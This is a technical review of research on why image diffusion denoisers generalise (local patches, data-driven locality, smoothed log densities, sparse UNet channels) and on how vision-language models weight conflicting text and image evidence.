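| Window width and position | Faces, 10,000 images | Faces, 100,000 | ImageNet, 10,000 | ImageNet, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No windows | 9.69 | 2.63 | 52.57 | 17.31 |
| 3 to 13, first six layers | 8.46 | 2.55 | 43.87 | 18.07 |
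| 3 to 13, every other layer | 11.89 | 2.50 | 37.64 | 18.43 |
| 3 to 13, last six layers | 18.07 | 2.43 | 59.85 | 17.58 |
| 5, first six layers | 12.98 | 2.33 | 40.74 | 17.87 |
| 3 to 7, first nine layers | 7.23 | 3.10 | 29.25 | 23.79 |
| 5 to 9, first nine layers | 7.88 | 2.86 | 37.87 | 19.36 |

With 10,000 images, windows in the early layers usually improved the FID, and narrow windows in nine layers improved it most. With 100,000 images, the same narrow windows made it worse. This is expected if locality acts as prior knowledge, which helps most when data are scarce. Other factors matter too, because 5 × 5 windows in six early layers gave a worse FID on 10,000 faces than no windows. Small differences in FID may also be due to chance. On photographs of towers, changing the random seed, the data split and the batch size moved the unrestricted network's FID from 10.6 to 13.9.

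The window experiment is causal evidence that locality affects generalisation, but it does not explain how the filters adapt to each image. An and colleagues found that the attention maps were highly consistent across images, so the preference for nearby pixels is close to a fixed weighting. Some other part of the calculation, or small differences between the maps, must adjust the filters to each image's edges.

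### A denoiser made of patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, replaced the network with a formula. They began with the memorising denoiser, which averages whole training images, and imposed two properties of convolutional networks on it. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it, and translation symmetry means that the same rule applies at every position.

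The best denoiser for the training set under these constraints has an exact formula. Let Y be the noisy patch around a pixel, let q run over every patch of every training image, and let c(q) be the value at the centre of q. Apart from a rescaling of the images, the output at that pixel is

Σ p(q)c(q), with p(q) proportional to exp(−|Y − q|²/2σ²).

Suppose the only training image is a row of six pixels, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the patches are three pixels wide. The training patches are (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). For the noisy patch (0.1, 0.4, 0.9) and σ = 0.5, they get weightings of 0.10, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.07, and the output is 0.40. At σ = 0.1, the second patch gets almost all the weighting, and the output is 0. The weighting changes with the input and the noise level, although the formula has no trained parameters.

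Applying the formula repeatedly to generate an image produces a mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process converges, each pixel ends with the value at the centre of the training patch most similar to the patch around it. Distant pixels can get their values from different training images. If the training set contains one black and one white image and the patches are 3 × 3, the model can generate any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. With translation symmetry alone, it could generate only shifted copies of the two training images.

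### How well the patches predict trained networks

To compare the model with trained networks, Kamb and Ganguli started both from the same random noise. They chose the patch size at each noise level to match the network, from large patches at high noise to patches below about 5 pixels near the end. They measured the median r², the squared correlation between the two images' pixel values. For ResNets, which keep the same resolution throughout, it was 0.94 for handwritten digits, 0.90 for clothes, 0.90 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for faces. For UNets, it was 0.89 for digits, 0.93 for clothes and 0.90 for CIFAR-10. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher values for some datasets, such as 0.95 for CIFAR-10.

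The model also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps of generation, the patches are so small that what forms in one place cannot depend on how many legs have formed elsewhere. The model also correctly predicted the effect of a change to the architecture. Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros, which mark its borders. When Kamb and Ganguli joined opposite edges instead, the trained network produced mostly textures rather than recognisable digits, and so did a version of the model without borders.

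The UNet trained on faces was an exception, in that a model that compares each patch only with training patches from the same position predicted the UNet's images better, with a median r² of 0.90. Position is useful here because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every photograph. A UNet's output can depend on the whole image and therefore on a pixel's position, whereas each output of the ResNet could depend on at most 17 × 17 of the 32 × 32 pixels.

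Attention caused a larger discrepancy between the model and the network. For a UNet with attention layers, trained on CIFAR-10, the model's median r² was 0.77 over 100 images, compared with 0.48 for the memorising denoiser. In many of these images, the network produced a coherent object where the model produced a patchwork of similar shapes and colours.

### What a solvable model can explain

A formula that imitates a network lets researchers derive consequences exactly and predict what a change will do. This formula also offers an explanation of why the network behaves as it does. A denoiser that has to be local and treat all positions alike, and that otherwise minimises its training error, will build mosaics. The derivation does not show that gradient descent reaches this optimum, so the explanation depends on assuming that it does.

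The model does not show how the network computes its output. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 1,024 pixels each, so the formula compares every noisy patch with about 51 million training patches. A convolutional network instead applies filters and rectifiers in sequence, so it must arrive at similar images by other steps. The formula is also a complicated explanation because it contains the whole training set. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) examines whether a simpler theory is possible, one that depends on the training data only through a few parameters.

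Similar images do not guarantee similar filters either, so a high r² between final images is weak evidence about the weighting at each step. Differentiating the formula gives the covariance between c(q) and each pixel of q under the current weightings, divided by σ². In the six-pixel example, the Jacobian row is (0.16, 0.96, 0.16) at σ = 0.5 and almost zero at σ = 0.1, where a single patch determines the output. The model uses the noisy pixels to choose among clean training pixels, whereas the bias-free networks of Mohan and colleagues average the noisy pixels themselves, with weightings that sum to about one.

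The model takes its patch size from measurements of the trained network, so it cannot explain that size. A UNet's architecture does not determine the size either, because any output pixel could depend on the whole image.

### Locality from correlations between pixels

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the images determine this size. They use the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser, which can use any pixel in the image. If its weightings are still local, the cause must be the data.

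Suppose, for example, that each pixel in a long row has variance 1, and that the correlation between two pixels is 0.9 for immediate neighbours and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step. The Wiener filter's weights then also shrink by a constant factor with each step.

| Noise variance | Weighting of the pixel itself | One step away | Two steps away | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
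| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Pixels three steps apart still have a correlation of 0.73, but at low noise the filter hardly uses pixels that far away because closer ones already provide most of the same information. With stronger noise, the filter widens because it needs more pixels. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure this pattern in trained networks, which used large patches at high noise and small ones at low noise, but it follows from the correlations.

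Correlations in a dataset can make a network sensitive to patterns of distant pixels rather than compact patches. Lukoianov and colleagues found local sensitivity in networks trained on the varied photographs of CIFAR-10. In networks trained on centred faces, the sensitivity followed correlations between distant pixels, for example across the two eyes. They also introduced correlations between chosen distant pixels in a training set, using edits too slight for people to notice. Networks trained on the edited images developed the corresponding non-local patterns. The architecture was unchanged, so the edited data must have caused the difference.

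Lukoianov and colleagues then compared how well several formulas predict a trained UNet's images. The plain Wiener filter did better than all the earlier models based on the memorising denoiser. Replacing Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with regions computed from the data gave the best predictions and removed the need to measure a patch size. They conclude that a network's main role is to capture the locality already present in the data, though its architecture still affects image quality. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) similarly relates the locality of denoisers to "phases" of the data distribution, by analogy with phases in physics.

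However, the derivation assumes that a denoiser's sensitivity is the same for every input image, so it cannot explain why a filter stops at the edges in a particular image. It explains how far a filter reaches on average. The success of the Wiener filter suggests that this average accounts for much of a network's output; the adaptive part is in what this linear filter does not predict.

### Smoothing the log density

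*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that does allow for adaptation. At a known noise level, the best denoiser's correction to an image y is again σ²∇log p(y), where p is the density of noisy images. If p is a sum of bell curves around the training images, this denoiser memorises them, but networks tend to learn smoother functions. The paper represents that tendency by averaging the gradient over nearby inputs. If the averaging is the same everywhere, this is equivalent to smoothing log p.

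Smoothing the log density has a different effect from smoothing the density. If the training data are two points on a horizontal line, (0, 0) and (1, 0), and σ = 0.1, the density midway between them is about 130,000 times lower than at either point. Averaging the log density over a bell curve with standard deviation 0.25 reduces this ratio to about 15, so the generator can produce new points along the line.

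In the vertical direction, the log density at height h is −h²/0.02 plus a constant. Averaging replaces h² with h² + 0.0625, which changes only the constant, so the generated points keep their vertical spread of 0.1. Smoothing the density itself would increase that spread to √(0.01 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.27. Averaging the log density in every direction therefore spreads the points along the line but not away from it.

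Farghly and colleagues prove that when the data lie in a flat set, smoothing in all directions is exactly equivalent to smoothing only along the set. For a curved set, they derive a bound on the difference between the two. The bound is larger when the set is more curved or the smoothing across it is stronger. Where the bound is small, the smoothing adapts to the data's geometry, since the directions along a curved set change from point to point.

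In their experiments, they compressed 100 images of the digit 4 to 32 numbers each and generated new images from the smoothed gradient. The new images still looked like the digit 4, while smoothing the density quickly destroyed the shape. Smoothing the gradient had a much smaller advantage for images made directly of pixels. On artificial images of a spot moving around a circle, smoothing the gradient equally in all directions was only slightly better than smoothing the density. Smoothing it along the true set of images worked much better, but this requires knowing the set in advance.

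The result also depends on the amount of smoothing. When the training points lay on a wavy circle, light smoothing kept the waves, stronger smoothing produced a plain circle, and the strongest moved the generated points to the centre. Real images form highly curved sets, so Farghly and colleagues suspect that convolutions or attention must also influence the type of smoothing. They did not examine trained networks. Their argument shows how a general preference for smooth functions can preserve the shape of the data, but it does not identify the smoothing a particular network applies.

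### Experiments that separate the explanations

The edited-pixel experiment is the clearest evidence that the architecture alone doesn't explain locality, because the same kind of network learned non-local patterns when the correlations changed. The shuffled faces are equally strong evidence that the data alone can't explain it. Shuffling leaves the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix unchanged, so even the Wiener filter would do as well as before, but the convolutional network did much worse.

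Both results make sense if the data determine which patterns are useful and the architecture limits which of them a network can learn easily. A UNet can learn a link between distant pixels, but the 17 × 17 ResNet could not use such a link in a single step, however strongly the pixels were correlated. Harmonic patterns also seem to depend on the architecture more than local filters do, since the transformer and the UNet were trained on the same images and only the UNet had harmonic eigenvectors.

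Other findings do not help decide between the views. Correlations between pixels could explain why filters widen with noise, but so could Kamb and Ganguli's patches. Generating new images is compatible with local patches, a linear filter and a smoothed log density. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* separates novelty (generated images are not copies) from fidelity (they resemble real ones). Blurring can produce novelty without fidelity, so novelty alone is a poor test of whether an explanation is right.

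None of these experiments directly compares how different architectures adapt their filters to the edges in an image. The artificial images with smooth contours would allow such a comparison, because theory gives the fastest rate at which the error can fall. One could train a transformer on them and measure its error and its filters near the contours. If it reached the optimal rate without harmonic eigenvectors, convolution would be only one of several ways to adapt to geometry. If it fell short while the UNet did not, that would be evidence that the adaptation depends on convolution and rectifiers as well as on the data.

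## Internal channels of a denoiser and the images they describe

The Jacobian shows how a denoiser's output depends on its input, but not what the layers in between respond to. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) examined those layers in *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images*. They found that each image strongly activates only a minority of the channels in the middle of a trained UNet, and that the average activity of these channels describes the image's content. Whether the network uses this description to set its filters is a separate question.

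### The network and its middle block

A UNet reduces an image's resolution in steps and then restores it. At each step, its layers produce channels, each of which is a small image. The network in this study has three encoder blocks, a middle block and three decoder blocks, with 13 million parameters. Its inputs are colour photographs of 64 × 64 pixels. Every time the resolution halves, the number of channels doubles, from 64 in the first block to 512 in the middle block, where each channel has 8 × 8 positions.

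By the end of the middle block, a unit's activity can depend on an area of 84 × 84 pixels, larger than the whole image, so the network can respond to large structures without attention layers. Skip connections carry the encoder's activity directly to the decoder, so fine detail does not have to pass through the middle block.

Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli trained the network on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, using squared error and no labels. It is a blind denoiser, which they say makes its internal layers simpler to analyse. They averaged each middle-block channel over its 64 positions. This gives φ, a list of 512 numbers for each noisy image, which itself contains 12,288.

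### Counting the active channels

The participation ratio measures how many channels are active. For channel averages φ₁, φ₂, … it is

(Σφⱼ)² / Σφⱼ².

If four channels have averages of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the ratio is 4²/(9 + 1) = 1.6. It would be 4 if all four were equally active and 1 if only one were active, so a weakly active channel counts as a fraction of a channel.

In the middle block, the effective number of active channels is about 20 to 30 per cent of the total, or roughly 100 to 150 out of 512. Activity becomes sparse here, with a minority of channels accounting for most of it, and the researchers infer that noise removal begins in this block.

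The inference follows the logic of classical denoising, in which a few patterns describe the clean image, so removing the others removes mostly noise. *Natural Image Statistics, Visual Representation, and Denoising* (Thobani, Leshchenko and Simoncelli, 2026) reviews the sparse coding models of the 1990s, which describe images using a few patterns.

However, sparsity can have other causes. A rectifier whose input follows a bell curve centred on zero is off half the time. If every channel behaved this way, with the same activity at all 64 positions, the participation ratio would be about 32 per cent of the number of channels, even without training. If activity varied independently across the 64 positions, averaging over them would raise this to 97 per cent. The measured values are below both figures, but close enough to the first that the same network before training would be a useful comparison.

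Training with noise can also make activity sparse. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that noisy training in effect adds three terms to the loss, which lead neurons to specialise and fire sparsely. We would therefore expect some sparsity in a denoiser whatever its channels do, so sparsity is weak evidence that the channels set the filters.

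### What changes with the noise level

The channel averages are stable over a broad range of noise levels. When the researchers sorted images into groups by these averages, they got similar groups at different noise levels. When the noise is very weak, however, the averages shrink towards zero. Ideally they would all be zero for a clean image, but only about a third of the channels came close.

A denoiser's filters widen as the noise gets stronger, so something in the network must change with σ. The channel averages mostly do not, which makes them better candidates for selecting which patterns to keep than for setting how widely to average. Information about σ could instead be in other blocks, or in how activity is arranged within each channel, which the average does not capture.

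### Generating images from a description

To find out what φ describes, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli generated new images with the same φ as a given photograph. The procedure, which they call stochastic reconstruction, uses the same network to compute the description and to remove the noise:

1. Add noise to the photograph, run it through the network and record the 512 averages.
2. Start a new image from random noise.
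3. Bring the averages for this noisy image into agreement with the recorded ones.
4. Run the denoiser, move the image part of the way towards its output, and add a smaller amount of fresh noise.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until almost no noise is left.

The third step, matching, strongly affects the result. With the same starting noise, a single pass through the network produced a very different output after matching, and the large structures of the photograph began to appear in it. The researchers checked test images over a range of σ and found that matching did not change the estimated noise level. This fits the finding that the averages depend little on σ.

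Starting again from different noise gives a different image with the same description. φ fixes only what all these images have in common. The large structures stay where they were in the original photograph, while the fine details appear in different places.

### How an average can contain position

It is surprising that anything stays in place, because averaging a channel discards the position of its activity. A channel active only in the top left corner has the same average as one equally active only in the bottom right. But here too, zeros around each image mark its borders, and a unit in the middle block can depend on the whole image. A channel could therefore respond to a bright area only when it is at the top. Its average would then show where the bright area is, even though it doesn't show where the channel was active. This explanation is plausible but would need its own test.

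The channels contain information about position, at least in related networks. Loos and Linhardt (2025), in *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, studied Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that run a UNet on compressed images. They trained a linear probe, which computes weighted sums of its inputs, to predict a position's row and column from the activity of all channels there. In the low-resolution blocks, the probe was right more than 90 per cent of the time. These models also have attention layers, so the accuracy may not be the same in a purely convolutional network.

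Loos and Linhardt also found small patches of unusually strong activity, mostly 2 × 2 positions, which did not seem to reflect only the local image content. In one model, about a quarter of the images had at least one such patch in the decoder. A similar patch in an 8 × 8 channel could distort the channel's average. If its four positions had ten times the normal activity, the average would rise by 56 per cent.

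### Common and specialised channels

The channels divide into two kinds. The researchers set each channel's threshold for being active at the highest average it reached on any image without noise. Specialised channels are barely active for most images and respond to particular patterns. One, for example, responds to images whose left and right halves mirror each other. Common channels are active for many images, have larger averages, respond to a wider range of orientations and levels of detail, and change least with the noise level. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli suggest that common channels represent properties shared by most images, such as brightness and the overall layout of a scene, but say that these channels are harder to interpret.

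Individual channels may not be the best units for this kind of analysis. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2025) instead extracts interpretable features from diffusion models using sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activity with a few features at a time.

Every channel is active for some images, but different images activate different sets of channels. Suppose that channel A is active for all images, B only for butterflies and C only for trays of food. On a plot with one axis for each channel, the butterflies lie in the plane of A and B and the trays in the plane of A and C. With all 512 channels, the descriptions of images similarly lie in a collection of flat sets, each with about 100 to 150 dimensions. There are more than 10¹³⁰ ways to choose that many channels, but images tend to share the same combinations because some patterns often occur together.

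Mohan and colleagues also describe their denoisers as projecting images onto a "union of low-dimensional subspaces". Those subspaces consist of images and are spanned by the Jacobian's leading eigenvectors, whereas the flat sets here consist of lists of channel averages. An image could lie in a low-dimensional set in both senses even if the active channels did not determine the eigenvectors.

### Distance between descriptions

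Images with similar descriptions look similar. The images closest in description to a photograph of a butterfly showed other butterflies, and those closest to a tray of food showed other collections of similar objects. The images closest in pixel values had much less in common with the original photographs.

Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli made this comparison more precise by using the distribution of images that each description generates. For two such distributions, p₁ and p₂, they measure the difference as

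d² = ∫ (E₁|∇log p₁ − ∇log p₂|² + E₂|∇log p₁ − ∇log p₂|²) σ dσ.

At each noise level σ, p is the density of the noisy images, and E₁ and E₂ are averages over noisy images from the first and second distributions. Since σ²∇log p is the best denoiser's correction, the formula compares the best corrections under the two descriptions. The integral equals the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart. For two bell curves with the same variance s² and means m apart, the gradients of log p at noise level σ differ by m/(s² + σ²), and d² is m²/s².

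For randomly chosen pairs of descriptions, the researchers compared d² with the squared distance between the two lists of 512 numbers. The ratio varied by a factor of at most 2.9, so d was proportional to the internal distance to within a factor of about 1.7. Some relation is expected because the generating procedure imposes the description on the images, but the procedure does not force the ratio to be so nearly constant. However, most random pairs of ImageNet photographs are quite different, so this test is less informative about small differences between similar images.

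### Groups of similar scenes

The researchers applied k-means clustering to the descriptions to look for groups of images. This method assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of cluster centres, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats both steps.

The clusters only partly matched ImageNet's labels. One contained various circular objects, another had athletes and dogs on grass, and a third had sea creatures against blue backgrounds. The clusters grouped dogs by pose rather than breed, and cars by orientation rather than make. When the researchers started the method from the centres of the labelled classes, it moved away from those centres and found the same kind of groups. They conclude that the patterns useful for removing noise do not correspond to the identities of objects. This makes sense, since knowing that a dark shape faces left helps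 a denoiser predict its outline, whereas knowing the breed may add little.

The evidence that the clusters are separate is weaker. In 100 random pairs of clusters, the centres were always more than two standard deviations apart, measured along the line between them, while the labelled classes overlapped much more. But k-means can pass this test on data without clusters. If it cuts a single bell curve in half, the centres of the halves are 2.6 standard deviations apart, using the spread within each half. The comparison with the labels is also uneven, because k-means chooses its groups to be compact in φ and the people who labelled the photographs did not. So k-means may be dividing a continuous range of descriptions into regions.

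### From active channels to filters

The generated images show that φ alone cannot determine the filters. Images with the same φ have fine details in different places, and a good denoiser's filters have to stop at edges wherever they are. The edge positions must therefore reach the decoder through either the arrangement of activity within the channels or the skip connections. The averages could still influence the filters, for example by determining which kinds of pattern the decoder keeps.

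Matching the averages changes the output, but this does not establish such an influence either. Let x be a detail that reaches a decoder unit through a skip connection, c the contribution of a middle-block channel, and r the rectifier. The decoder might compute r(x + c) or r(x) + c. If x = 1, raising c from 0 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 3 in both cases. If c is lowered to −2 instead, the first version gives 0 and its slope with respect to x falls from 1 to 0, so the channel has switched off the filter for this detail. The second version gives −1 but its slope is still 1, so the channel adds its own content to the image without changing how the network filters anything else.

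Telling these cases apart requires changing the channels and measuring both the output and the Jacobian. One could compute the Jacobian's leading eigenvectors for a noisy image, add a constant to one specialised channel, and recompute them with the same input pixels and skip connections. If the channel helps to set the filters, strengthening it should raise the eigenvalues of the patterns it responds to, and weakening it should lower them. Equally large random changes to the middle block would be a control. Changing the channel at only one of its 64 positions would show whether it affects filters only in that part of the image.

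The constant must stay the same while one measures the derivatives. Overwriting the channel with fixed values would stop it from responding to the input, and the Jacobian could change just because that path was cut. Comparing many images without changing any channels would be easier but less informative, because images with similar descriptions may well have similar eigenvectors even if neither causes the other, since both depend on the image.

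No study covered here has done this experiment, and the existing results on channels and eigenvectors come from different networks. The channel study used a UNet trained on ImageNet, with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer. The harmonic eigenvectors came from a smaller, bias-free UNet trained on faces.

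## Vision-language models given conflicting text and images

A vision-language model answers questions about text and images given together. These models have billions of parameters, and some run only on their developers' servers, so researchers often cannot examine their layers as they would a denoiser's. Researchers can still give a model text and an image that disagree and measure how far its answer moves towards each, much as Orhan and Ma tested their small networks.

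### The cue-conflict method

The method comes from research on human perception. Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, asked people to judge the height of an object by sight and touch. They measured how variable the judgements were with each sense alone and used this to calculate the inverse-variance weighting of an ideal observer. They then compared this ideal with judgements made using both senses. A small conflict between the senses reveals the actual weighting, as it did for Orhan and Ma's networks. If a ridge looks 56 mm high, feels 52 mm high and seems equal to an ordinary ridge of 55 mm, vision has a weight of 0.75. People came close to the ideal, and they relied mainly on touch when the experimenters added visual noise.

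### Adding up log-evidence

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, applied the method to four models with publicly available parameters: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. They assembled 2,765 conflicts from collections of scanned documents (DocVQA), everyday photographs (VQAv2) and real-world scenes (RealworldQA). Each conflict consists of a question, an image that supports one answer and a short passage that supports another, and neither answer counts as correct. For the question "What color is the sky?", the photograph shows a blue sky and the passage describes a grey one.

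A model cannot answer halfway between blue and grey, so the researchers measured its preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the text answer's probability to the image answer's. If the text says grey, the image shows blue, and the model considers grey three times as probable, the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. A positive value means the model favours the text answer, and a negative value means it favours the image answer. To avoid penalising long answers, the researchers averaged each answer's log-probability over its tokens.

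They took this measurement with the question alone, with the passage added, with the image added, and with both. The question alone gives the prior, π. The passage changes the log-odds by e_T and the image by e_V, and these changes are the evidence from each source. If the two sources are independent once the true answer is given, their probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds with both sources present should then be

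s = π + e_T + e_V.

The evidence in this sum already reflects reliability, so reliability does not appear as a separate term. In the thermometer example, the error variances are 1 and 4. If the errors are Gaussian and the true temperature must be either 10 or 14 degrees, a reading of 10 from the first thermometer gives log-evidence of 4²/(2 × 1) = 8 for 10 degrees. A reading of 14 from the second gives 4²/(2 × 4) = 2 for 14 degrees. The first reading counts four times as much, in proportion to its reliability.

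A real model may give one type of source more or less influence than this. Barua and colleagues therefore added two weightings:

s = π + β_T e_T + β_V e_V.

Each combination of model and collection has a single fitted β_T and β_V, which stay the same across examples. Any adjustment for a blurred image or a garbled passage must therefore come from a change in the evidence.

For example, consider Qwen3.5-4B on undamaged inputs from RealworldQA. On average, the passage alone shifts its log-odds by 4.77 towards the text answer, the image alone shifts them by 1.65 towards the image answer, and the prior is −0.10. The fitted weightings are 0.477 for text and 0.707 for images, which gives

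−0.10 + 0.477 × 4.77 − 0.707 × 1.65 = 1.00.

Log-odds of 1.00 correspond to a probability of 0.73 for the text answer. If both weightings were 1, the log-odds would be 3.02 and the probability 0.95.

### Unseen combinations of damage

To vary reliability, Barua and colleagues blurred the images with a radius of up to 32 pixels and replaced some or all of the words in the passages with random ones. They combined six levels of blur with six levels of word replacement, each including no damage, for 36 conditions. In most cases, preferences shifted gradually towards the less damaged source. In the scanned documents, however, even the lightest blur moved Qwen3.5-4B from the image answer to the text answer, probably because it made small print illegible.

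The researchers fitted the weightings on the 11 conditions in which at most one source was damaged, then used them to predict the log-odds for new examples in the 25 conditions in which both sources were damaged. The rule still received the model's answers to each damaged source alone, so this tests how the model combines evidence, not how it extracts it. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the log-odds that each rule explains, averaged over the three collections.

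| Rule | Fitted numbers | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gemma3 | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident source alone | 0 | 0.609 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.592 |
| Sum with both weightings equal to 1 | 0 | 0.717 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 0.852 | 0.800 | 0.692 | 0.860 |
| Weighted sum plus a term for e_T × e_V | 3 | 0.851 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.860 |
| Weighted sum with a free prior and a constant | 4 | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.690 | 0.866 |

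The weighted sum predicts three of the models well and Gemma3 less well. Adding a product term, which lets the weight on the text depend on the image evidence, barely improves the predictions. Fitting the weight on the prior freely helps slightly for Qwen3.5, because that model gives its prior only 0.53 to 0.66 of the weight Bayes' rule requires.

Following the more confident source predicts the answers much less well than the weighted sum does, which Barua and colleagues take as evidence that the models blend their sources. But this comparison favours the weighted sum, because it has two fitted parameters and the other rule has none. The plain sum, which also has no fitted parameters, beats following the more confident source by 0.11 for Qwen2.5-VL and by only about 0.03 for the other models.

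A random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, provides better evidence against switching. The researchers trained one on the same three measurements, with all 36 conditions represented. It could have learned to pick the more confident source and scale down the result, but it improved R² over the weighted sum by at most 0.015.

The weightings fitted on blur and random words also worked for other kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out random pixels and had a language model rewrite the passages to give weaker support. For example, a passage about a brand name "clearly visible" on a pair of skis became one about partial lettering, then one that did not mention the brand. The original weightings predicted the answers about as well as newly fitted ones, with R² at most 0.021 lower. This supports treating the weightings as fixed while the evidence changes with each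 input.

Log-odds are only a proxy for what a model would write. When the models reasoned before choosing between the two answers, 75 to 82 per cent of their choices agreed with the log-odds, excluding cases where the choice depended on the order of the options. Agreement rose to between 82 and 94 per cent when the log-odds were far from zero.

### Following the text while weighting images more

The model can follow the text even when it weights the image more heavily, because each source's influence is its weighting multiplied by the strength of its evidence. In the RealworldQA example, Qwen3.5-4B weights images about 1.5 times as heavily as text, but the text evidence is 2.9 times as strong, so the text contributes nearly twice as much. The text evidence is stronger partly because the researchers built the conflicts with one answer stated outright in the passage, while the model has to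 work out the other from the image.

The table gives the range of both ratios over the three collections, with undamaged inputs for the evidence.

| Model | Text weighting ÷ image weighting | Text evidence ÷ image evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06 to 1.45 | 1.36 to 2.66 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56 to 0.68 | 1.44 to 2.88 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.96 to 1.27 | 1.41 to 3.77 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.56 to 0.65 | 1.86 to 3.07 |

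Text evidence is stronger in every case, and Barua and colleagues argue that this may largely explain the "blind faith in text" that earlier research reported. The same reasoning explains why Qwen3.5-4B's preference changes between collections. The model weights images more heavily in all three, but the text's contribution rises from 0.95 times the image's in the scanned documents to 1.94 times in RealworldQA.

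These weightings are relative to the model's answers to each source alone, so they depend on how the model is prompted for those answers. If a new prompt doubled the evidence measured from images alone but didn't change the model's answers to text and images together, the fitted image weighting would halve. The wording can matter a great deal, as with Gemma3, which gave the supplied answers almost no probability until the researchers started its reply with "The answer is".

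For at least some models, the ratio of text weighting to image weighting is more trustworthy than either value alone. Averaging each condition over many examples before fitting raises Qwen3.5-4B's image weighting on RealworldQA from 0.71 to 0.92 and its text weighting from 0.48 to 0.58, but the ratio changes only from 0.68 to 0.63. Noise in the measured evidence could explain why the weightings are lower without averaging, since noise in a predictor usually reduces its fitted coefficient. For Gemma3-4B, however, averaging lowers the ratio from 1.27 to 0.95, so it is unclear which source that model weights more heavily.

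### Accurate models with poor weightings

A conflict without a correct answer can show how a model weights text and images, but researchers need questions with known answers to judge whether that weighting is good. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* tested nine models on three tasks of this kind: estimating the ratio of two line lengths, the position of a marker on a line, and the distance between the ends of a path through a maze.

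GPT-5 Mini, which gave the maze images too much influence, was nevertheless among the most accurate models overall. Its typical error in the maze task was 0.01 from text and 0.2 from images, in units of the error one would make by always guessing the middle of the range. If these errors are independent and neither source is biased, the ideal weighting of the image is

0.01²/(0.01² + 0.2²) = 0.0025,

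or a quarter of 1 per cent. An image weighting of just 5 per cent would almost double the squared error.

Llama-4 Maverick had smaller errors than the best linear combination of its separate answers, and a random forest predicted the model's combined answers better than a linear rule did. The additive rule that fits the models of Barua and colleagues may therefore not hold for every model or task.

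The study also scored whether models relied more on prior knowledge when they should, for example when the images were blurred or the prompt included more earlier trials. A model gained a point for each change in the right direction and lost one for each change in the wrong direction, regardless of size. A high score can therefore be evidence that a model adapts, but the score doesn't measure whether the changes are the right size. The scoring was also lenient, because a model would gain a point even if its reliance on prior knowledge did not change. GPT-5 Mini had the highest total, about 12 out of 15, despite its poor weighting of the maze images.

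### Averages that hide copying

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compared the weights that six models gave to images and text with the ideal weights. The models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1. An image showed the marker at one of six levels of blur and noise, and a sentence gave its position either exactly or as an interval, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". The researchers made the two sources disagree by 0.05 or 0.10 and used the models' answers to calculate the image's weight.

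They calculated the ideal weighting in two ways. The first treats the sentence as a bell curve, as in the thermometer example. The second treats every value in the interval as equally likely, which is closer to what the sentence means. If the image gives a precise reading of 0.57 and the sentence gives an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the first method moves the answer towards 0.5, even though the interval gives no reason to do so.

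The table shows how much each model's image weighting changed for a given change in the ideal weighting. A slope of 1 matches the ideal change, and a slope of 0 means the weighting stayed fixed. The last column shows the interval comparison repeated without the instruction to combine the sources.

| Model | Slope, bell curve | Slope, interval | Slope, interval, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | Not tested |
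| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

All six models gave more weight to more reliable images, but adjusted the weight by less than the ideal amount. Several also gave images too little weight overall. The models' average image weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, compared with ideal averages of 0.15 to 0.54. Xie and Alanwar regard some weights as too high, such as the 0.70 that Qwen3-VL-32B gave a clean image paired with an exact sentence.

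Between 39 and 78 per cent of the answers were exact copies of the interval's midpoint. An average image weighting of 0.3 can therefore mean that a model copies the text in seven trials out of ten and follows the image in the other three. If the text gives 0.50 and the image 0.60, those ten answers average 0.53, the same as if the model had answered 0.53 every time.

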